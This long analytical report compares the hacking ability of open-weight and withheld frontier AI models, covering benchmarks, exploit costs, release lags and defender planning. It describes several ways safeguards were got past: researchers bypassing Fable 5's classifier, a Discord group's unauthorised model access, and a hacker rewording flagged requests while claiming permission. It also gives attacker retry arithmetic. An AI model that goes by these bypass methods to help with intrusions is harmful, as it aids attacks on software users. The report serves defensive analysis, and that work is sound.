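CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint report two weeks later gives it 24%. Neither report explains the difference of about half a flag per flaw. Chance is a possible but unlikely cause, since it would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty if both scores have the 0.9-point standard error that CAISI gives for its own.

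A change in scoring is a more plausible explanation. Lee and Brumley count a flag if the model earned it in any of three attempts. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard instead averages over all attempts. The same runs score higher under the first rule. CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captured, but the joint report does not say how it combined attempts.

The prompts may have differed too. ExploitBench has an optional setting in which the test software sends the model reminders, for example to keep going or to finish up, and CAISI used it for the July report. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 gained at least partial control on 13 flaws without the reminders and 22 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, stayed at 3.

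It is safest to compare scores only within one report. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint report, while Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the other. Comparing Kimi K3's 32% with GLM-5.2's 21% would make Kimi K3's lead look like 11 points instead of the 8 shown in the joint report.

### A short lag and a large level gap

CAISI's results show that an open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be far weaker. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, with similar hacking ability, a little over four months later. In between, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At release, GLM-5.2 therefore had a lag of about four months, but the level gap between it and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench was 36 points. The lag is measured from Opus 4.6, so it would have been the same if Mythos Preview had scored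 97% instead of 57%.

The cyber range shows the same pattern. AISI described GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, as only the second model to finish one of its simulated attacks. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. Kimi K3's one success came less than three months after GPT-5.5's release, which taken alone suggests a very short lag. On average, though, Kimi K3 reached step 17, against 28.5 for the leading closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Excluding the run that reached the final step, 32, it averaged about step 15.

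The size of the gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were first compared largely on benchmarks where scores were already close to the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. Even on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which still leave plenty of room for higher scores, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview. Someone relying only on those puzzles would have picked the wrong closed model to represent an attacker who writes exploits.

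CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, and the joint assessment did the same with its closed models. The closed models' high scores are therefore a much better measure of what a spy with stolen weights could do than of what a criminal could do with an ordinary account.

The open-weight models' scores need little adjustment for refusals. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, but GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, so removing its refusals would probably have raised its ExploitBench score very little. AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks.

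The Decoder suggests one reason why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at writing exploits. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would lack answers to them. If that is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open-weight ones. But this explanation is speculative and relies on an accusation, and Kimi K3 was still better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before it.

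### What retries can and cannot do

An attacker may not care that a model usually fails if one success is enough. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent and nobody notices them, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per run | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 22 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (best closed model) | 70% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
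| 60% (next best) | 60% | 84% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% (Kimi K3) | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 90% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On these assumptions, an attacker with Kimi K3 needs 22 runs to reach the 90% chance of success that the best closed model reaches in two. A patient attacker can overcome that handicap. The figure of 22 is very uncertain because it rests on one success in ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The number of runs needed could therefore be as low as 4 or as high as about 900.

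The assumptions also favour the attacker. If a model fails because it misunderstands something about the network, it may well fail in the same way the next time. And real companies watch their networks. Suppose that defenders notice one failed run in five and then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding, however many runs the attacker had planned, is

p / (p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

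Suppose each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of being detected, and detection ends the attack. Kimi K3, which succeeds on 10% of attempts, would then have a 36% chance of succeeding before it is caught. A closed model that succeeds on 70% of attempts would have a 92% chance. The one-in-five figure is invented, but any realistic chance of detection makes reliability more valuable and retries less valuable.

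Criminals who don't mind which company they break into can avoid both problems by trying each target once and moving on. Against 100 companies as poorly defended as the simulated one, a 10% success rate would mean about ten break-ins. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

On ExploitBench, by contrast, the score was 0 in 41, so there is no observed success rate to suggest that repeated attempts would work. That score alone does not prove that the true rate is zero. If every task were equally hard, it would be compatible with a success rate of up to 7%, and at that rate 32 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

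But the tasks are not equally hard, and the evidence suggests that the weaker models fail because they lack skill, not because of bad luck. Lee and Brumley gave every model three attempts at each flaw without reminders and three with them. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, each made 246 attempts without reaching full control. They were not simply running out of turns, since failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. Extra attempts did help Mythos Preview, which reached full control of 18 targets in its first three attempts at each, and of 21 when Cheng and colleagues counted all six.

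A model may succeed with better tools where retrying fails. With the standard set-up, GPT-5.5 did not reach full control in its six attempts at any flaw, but it did so on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. A skilled group could try to build something similar around Kimi K3. Kimi K3's 0 in 41 is therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do with the model and basic tools in July 2026, but weaker evidence of what an expert team could eventually do with it.

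### What a run costs

Open-weight models are cheap enough to make retries practical. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could pay for about 71 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. AISI also compared the costs of pairs of models on short tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28.

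At these prices, the cost of tokens will deter hardly anyone, whichever model they use. Even $85 is very little for work that would take a human expert 20 hours. But the prices do not show that open-weight models make successful attacks cheaper, because the expected cost of a success is the price of a run divided by the success rate. If Kimi K3 cost as much to run as GLM-5.2, a success on the range would cost about $460, compared with about $120 for a closed model at Opus prices that succeeded seven times in ten. Both figures are only illustrative because they borrow prices from other models. The contrast is starker on ExploitBench, where an average attempt without reminders cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $6.49 with GLM 5.1, but no attempt with GLM 5.1 had produced full control.

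The dollar figures also use prices advertised by the models' developers, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and says real costs may vary. An attacker who runs a private copy pays for the hardware even when it is idle. The cost per run is therefore high for a few runs and low for thousands, so private copies suit organised groups better than individuals.

### How long the preparation window lasts

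The preparation window most helps defenders who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws. Defenders without access to these models get only a warning, although they still benefit when a software company with access repairs its products.

The lag of four to seven months that AISI reported is a rough guide to how long the window lasts. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers included a route for the attacker to find. An open-weight model that matches a closed model in these simulations might still fail to break into a bank that the closed model could. For a well-defended organisation, the window is therefore probably longer than the range suggests. The simulation is more realistic for a small company with old software and nobody watching the network, and there the window for this kind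 of attack had largely closed once people could download Kimi K3.

A past lag is also a poor predictor of the next one. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The models it matched with GLM-5.2 all came out before those jumps, so the study could not show how long open-weight models take to reproduce a jump of that size.

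Anthropic was too optimistic about how long models as capable as Mythos Preview would take to become widely available. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues at the company forecast that this would happen in the next 6 to 12 months. On 29 September, a little over four months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in portraying its rival's model as dangerous. But if the announcement is right, a defender who trusted the May forecast and scheduled repairs for November would have been too late. Adding AISI's shortest lag, four months, to the date Mythos Preview was announced would have given a deadline in early August, about a week before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

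## Claude Mythos, a frontier model few people could use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest hacking model any company had described, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. For the next eight weeks only about 50 organisations had permission to use it. Analysts who used its scores as the baseline for attack capability were therefore judging attackers by a model that almost none of them had. There were still good reasons to do this, and the argument over them intensified in June, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 a few days later.

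### From restricted release to recall

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic describes the programme through which it shared Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted the makers of the most important software to fix their flaws before then. Eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

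Tech Brew (2026) reports that a group of outsiders on the chat service Discord had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. The group told Bloomberg that it had got in on the first day, 7 April. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was located. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

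On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. A week later it released a successor in two versions. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, went to Glasswing partners.

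Both models became unavailable within three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

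The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

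| Dates in 2026 | Access to the version without cyber safeguards | Access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 1 June | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Not yet released |
| 2 to 8 June | Expanding to about 200 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Not yet released |
| 9 to 12 June | Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Anyone with an account |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers (Mythos 5) | No customers |
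| 26 to 30 June | Some US organisations (Mythos 5) | No customers |
| From 1 July | Vetted organisations (Mythos 5) | Anyone with an account |

*The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that its other models, which include Mythos Preview, were not affected.*

Accounts of GLM-5.2's release date differ. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts it one day after the order. GMT8 Press' *Intelligent Chart* (2026) gives 17 June, possibly because of the time difference with China. According to Willison, Z.ai gave the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, which explains most of the disagreement. An offensive baseline should use 16 June, because before then subscribers were using a service that Z.ai controlled.

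### Attacks built from published patches

An attacker can compare the versions of a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. Security specialists call such a flaw an N-day. Finding the flaw this way used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave most users time to update.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much Anthropic's models shorten that time. They used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages, and 21 for the kernel, or core, of Windows. Each model had three attempts per flaw. It first had to crash the unpatched program, which shows that it has located the flaw, and then turn the crash into a working exploit. For Windows, that meant starting as an ordinary user and gaining full control of the machine.

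| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash (of 18) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploit (of 18) | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crash (of 21) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: full control (of 21) | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic then sold to the public, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at producing crashes but much worse at turning them into exploits. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When the researchers gave the models 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

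Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Users received the repairs for these flaws a median of 19 days after they appeared in Firefox's public source code. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, one of the faster ways to update a large organisation's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and does not force a restart until day 11.

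These results overstate what a real attacker could do in a few hours. The Firefox test used only one component, so an attacker would usually need further flaws to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine. The attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic also tested its models with their safeguards off.

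The study included no open-weight models, but the government tests allow a rough guess. AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which produced one Firefox exploit. If the two models are also about equal at this task, someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could have expected about one exploit where Mythos Preview produced eight. A company deciding whether it could wait three weeks to install an update would have reached a very different answer depending on whether it used GLM-5.2 or Mythos Preview as its baseline.

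### How far ahead of the trend

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several hacking tests and its release had not led to a disaster. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

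Epoch AI also found that people's comparisons had treated two versions of Mythos Preview as one model. Some published results came from an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The security start-up AISLE says even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor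 flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools used before.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. The choice of baseline therefore depends on which part of an attack an analyst is measuring. In April, an open-weight model may have been an acceptable substitute for the best closed model at finding flaws, but it was a poor one at exploiting them.

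The seven-month lead also makes the preparation window harder to forecast. Assuming the normal lag is the four to seven months that AISI reported, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 if they can copy a sudden jump as quickly as ordinary progress. If they instead stay on their own steady trend, they also have to make up the seven months by which Mythos Preview was early, and would match it between March and June 2027. Nobody could know in April which forecast was right, but according to Anthropic's later account of GLM-5.3, it was the earlier one.

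### What Mozilla did with its head start

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what a defender can do with early access. On 21 April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* puts the total for April at 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection.

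Mythos Preview was only partly responsible for Mozilla's results. Mozilla had started in February with Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, and had built software that lets a model test suspected flaws and discard those it cannot reproduce. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap it in. Other models working in the same system accounted for roughly 37 of April's repairs, more than Mozilla made from all sources in a normal month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

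Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this kind of work favours defenders in the long run. Attackers have traditionally been able to spend months looking for one flaw that everybody else has missed. If a model can find every flaw an expert could, defenders can use it to find those flaws too, and a program contains a finite number of them. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. It acknowledges that programs could become too complex for people to understand as AI writes more of the code, which could weaken this argument.

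Few software projects have 100 people to spare. Anthropic said in a second post called *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, that open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a total of 97 repairs for 1,596 reported flaws. Many of those reports were recent, and the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days, so the totals were bound to rise. But the figures suggest that a preparation window of any length is worth much less to a volunteer project than to Mozilla.

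### What a score measures when attackers are locked out

Benchmark scores don't measure who can use a model. Anyone with an account could use Fable 5 on 11 June and no customer could on 13 June, but the closed frontier was equally high on both days.

The same problem arises with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one set of weights. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks after the company switched off the fallback to Opus 4.8. A score for the underlying model therefore reflected what a Glasswing partner could do with it, but greatly overstated what a member of the public could do.

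In the spring of 2026, the Mythos scores were a forecast of what most attackers would be able to do later and an upper limit on what a few could do at the time. Whether the scores were the right baseline depends on how accurate the forecast was and how many attackers came close to the limit.

### Reasons to plan for the withheld model

The main reason to plan for the best closed model is still the early warning it gives. Anthropic warned in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that other developers might release models of this class without safeguards.

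Nathan Lambert objected to this reasoning within days of the April announcement. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued that people who fear an open-weight Mythos wrongly treat the gap between open-weight and closed models as fixed, and wrongly assume that a gap in general ability also applies to a specific skill such as hacking. He estimated that open-weight models usually trail closed ones by 6 to 18 months, and he expected them to fall further behind in general ability. He was less sure they would fall further behind in hacking, because developers can train models on the large amount of public code.

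He also guessed that Mythos Preview had about eight trillion parameters and estimated that running it would take around 100 high-end Nvidia chips and cost about $10,000 a day, though he stressed that these figures were rough. He thought such a model would make the best attackers more capable but would not give every teenager the means to attack.

Lambert was right that the lag between closed and open-weight models is not fixed, but AISI found that for hacking it had shrunk since 2025, to four to seven months, which counts against his argument. His cost estimate assumes that an open-weight model would have to be as large as Mythos Preview to match it, but GLM-5.2 has less than a tenth of the parameters he guessed Mythos Preview has. Even if his estimate were right, a state or a successful ransomware gang could afford $10,000 a day. His objection is a good reason to forecast with a wide range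 and to test open-weight models on hacking directly. It does not justify ignoring the closed frontier, because the money a software maker may waste by preparing too early matters less than the risk of leaving its users exposed by preparing too late.

Closed frontier models also indicate what capabilities a spy, an insider or a thief could get. The Discord group is evidence that this is a realistic concern, since it seems to have needed only a contractor's access and a good guess, with no state backing, and it kept using the model for two weeks. But the group never had the weights. It was using a service that Anthropic could monitor and shut off, and nobody reported any harm. The incident is therefore a weak guide to how much damage a thief could do, though it shows that a restricted release can fail immediately. A defence ministry has reason to plan for such attackers, but a hospital has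 little reason to unless a state might target it.

Attackers might also gain access to the capabilities of closed frontier models by bypassing the safeguards on public versions. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. But AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass.

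By Anthropic's account, that bypass gave attackers nothing new. Every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison is the right one because it measures marginal risk.

Anthropic has since built this comparison into its rules. In a July post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says it aims to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to any that adds nothing to existing tools. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have rated as severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find it then, but would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner can find it. The company with the most closely guarded model thus uses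 widely available ones as the baseline for what to block, and has less to block as open-weight models get stronger.

Finally, a thief inside a developer could obtain a model stronger than any with a published score. Several Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it. But nobody outside the company can measure an unannounced model, so the risk of theft is a reason to add a margin for the few attackers who might steal one, but it doesn't help estimate the capability of other attackers.

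### Saxe and Uren's case for the downloadable model

About a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who use a closed model take a risk, even if they can keep opening fake accounts and get the model to help. The developer logs what they do, and if it discovers them later, it can expose their methods, aims and targets. Saxe thinks this risk has held back many attackers since late 2025, when models became able to work through long tasks on their own.

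In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2 removed that risk. A criminal can run it on eight high-end chips in a warehouse, with nobody watching, and Saxe expects that training it to accept any request would be trivial. He predicts a black market in access to such models, like those in stolen passwords and malware, so attackers would not need their own hardware.

His evidence for the model's ability is weaker than his argument about privacy. He relies on users who rate it level with or just behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but both models scored far higher than it did at building exploits in CAISI's July tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a problem for his prediction. It had been downloadable since April, and one reader commented under his post that it was surprising criminals had not adopted it. The reader suggested that large models are hard to set up, and that renting them from another company brings back the risk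 of being watched.

Tom Uren reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), published by Lawfare on 26 June. He argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. His main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS studied the hacker's files and found that he often gave only vague instructions and left the rest to the model. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers, though he cites no test of this.

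The same case counts against Saxe's claim about deterrence, because logging did not deter this hacker. He used two closed models that could log everything, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When a model flagged a request, he reworded it and said he had permission. OALABS learned about him from files on a server he had broken into.

One careless man's case cannot settle the question. Saxe's argument concerns attackers with something to lose, such as an intelligence service that does not want an American company to learn its targets. Those attackers would avoid logged services and would also be the hardest to catch, so a shortage of known cases is equally consistent with logging deterring them and with them hiding their use well. Logging probably deters professionals more than amateurs. If so, GLM-5.2's release mattered most to careful,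 skilled groups and less to a beginner who was already getting what he wanted from a public service.

Uren concedes that open-weight models cannot yet run a whole campaign unaided, and says they mainly benefit experts. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. This amounts to using the best closed model as a forecast, so his advice is less opposed to using closed models as the measure than his title suggests. But he rejects the hope that restricting the best closed model will keep its capability away from attackers.

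### The advice each baseline gave in June 2026

A planner who took Mythos Preview as the baseline would have assumed that attackers could turn a published patch into an attack within hours. The sensible response was to install updates in days instead of weeks, starting with systems that face the internet. The planner would also have stopped relying on Microsoft's ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study "less likely" or "unlikely", and Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14. Software makers would have set themselves a deadline of August to be safe.

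With GLM-5.2 as the baseline, defenders would have focused on more ordinary problems: old flaws with known exploits, weak passwords and unmonitored networks. That was probably a better way for a small company to spend June, but it was dangerous for the maker of a browser or an operating system because it implied that difficult flaws could wait. Some measures, such as faster updates and good logs, made sense under either baseline.

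The choice of baseline mattered most in deciding who should have the best closed models. Someone who judged attackers by Mythos had a reason to keep it from them. The US government went further in June, when it treated a narrow bypass of Fable 5 as grounds for an order that took both new models away from everyone. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Someone who judged attackers by GLM-5.2 would have seen little benefit in these restrictions, because attackers already had a useful model that no government could recall, and the restrictions were keeping a better one from defenders. Saxe therefore wants the strongest models to reach as many defenders and security companies as possible, even if some attackers get them too.

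The direct harm from the June order was moderate. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or 9% to 16% of a preparation window of four to seven months. Defenders still had Opus 4.8, and the order did not require Anthropic to withdraw Mythos Preview from its partners. Because repairing flaws was taking longer than finding them, three weeks without the newest model probably delayed fewer repairs than those percentages suggest. But Mythos-class models can also write patches, so losing access to Fable 5 still mattered. Anthropic also admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which is a lasting drawback.

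Restricting access from the start probably harmed defenders more. About 200 organisations had permission to use Mythos Preview in June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Saxe's remedy is weak here because many of them could not have repaired the flaws any faster than they already were. But those with staff to spare, as Mozilla had, lost months in which they could have been making repairs. On 6 October, more than seven weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Anthropic opened an expanded programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer safeguards.

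## GLM-5.3, a downloadable model close to a withheld one

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai intended to let anyone download the model. But it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because it considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. It acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

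Baptista and Chen write in Reuters that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to the restricted access Anthropic had chosen for Mythos. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. A recent breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, supported that argument. The breach involved OpenAI's models, and Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate it because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests.

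### Z.ai's own scores

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes three hacking tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours per task (869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours per task (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

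The card labels the Mythos 5 column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", which is almost certainly wrong for these tests. Fable 5 passes cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so with the fallback on it should have scored about 40% on ExploitBench, as Opus 4.8 did, but the column shows 78%. The figures must be for the same model without its cyber safeguards, which is Mythos 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) also compares Z.ai's results with those of Mythos 5.

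An ordinary customer who sent Fable 5 a hacking request in August got an answer from Opus 4.8 at best, and GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8 on every line of the table. The downloadable model was therefore better at building exploits than what Anthropic's public service would provide, though well behind Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3 came first on only one of the three tests, CyberGym, which is the least informative of them. The model gets a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired program, and has to write an input that crashes the program. GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 is about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. CyberGym also barely separates models that differ greatly on other measures. GLM-5.2 was 7 points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym and 54 points behind on ExploitBench. Crashes also yield few useful discoveries. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the CyberGym paper reports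 759 crashes, from which people confirmed only nine new flaws.

ExploitGym tests how well models build exploits within a time limit. Mythos 5 solved 1.7 times as many tasks as GLM-5.3 with two hours per task and 1.9 times as many with six, so extra time helped the closed model more. Z.ai calculated the time using each model's typical speed, which is 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. This favours GLM-5.3 over Kimi K3, but most of GLM-5.3's lead comes from skill. It solved 105 tasks with two hours for each, while Kimi K3 solved 36 with two hours and 70 with six, even though Kimi K3 can generate about as many tokens in six hours as GLM-5.3 can in two. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on slower hardware would need more time to get the same results.

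The comparison with the American models is less certain. Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max as models it ran itself on ExploitGym. It therefore probably took the closed models' scores from elsewhere, and the test settings may have differed.

### What two more months of training added

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to post-training, when a developer trains a model on particular kinds of task after it has learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks to get better at finding flaws, so the capability was less accidental than "emergent" suggests.

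Anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.2 could also run GLM-5.3, because the two models are the same size. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. It has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The improvement also suggests that GLM-5.2's scores understated what an expert team could make it do. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 in June, and about two months later Z.ai had more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score without a new base model. A state with enough chips and skilled staff could in principle have made much of the same improvement in private. Tse and colleagues recommended measuring this kind of hidden potential, which was large in this case. But few attackers could repeat the work, because Z.ai had its own training data, software and experience with the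 model, so a criminal gang would have done better to wait for GLM-5.3 in August.

### Which date starts the lag

GLM-5.3's release can be dated to its announcement on 14 August or to the availability of its weights two weeks later, about 28 August. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the lag is 4.2 months to GLM-5.3's announcement and 4.7 months to its weights.

The first date is right for measuring how quickly Chinese developers catch up with American ones. The second, when the weights came out, is better for an offensive baseline. Until then, GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model in restricted release, and Z.ai could refuse or cut off a user. After that date, nobody could withdraw the copies. Hugging Face's page for the model lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which need less memory. That is too many copies to recall, although many of the downloads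 will be repeats or automated, so the count doesn't measure how many people run the model.

Attackers with influence over the developer are an exception, because the public dates are a poor guide to when they could have gained access. A Chinese intelligence service might have had GLM-5.3 before 14 August, just as an American one might have had early access to Mythos.

Two weeks is a small part of a lag of nearly five months, but the interval between service and download varies. It was three days for GLM-5.2 and more than two weeks for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which opened to users in October and had its weights released in November. An analyst who dates one model by its service and another by its download could mistake a change in release policy for a change in the lag.

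### Partial credit and complete exploits

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In the main result, which Blanco (2026) repeats in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56. On a second test, Fasano and colleagues found success rates of 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview.

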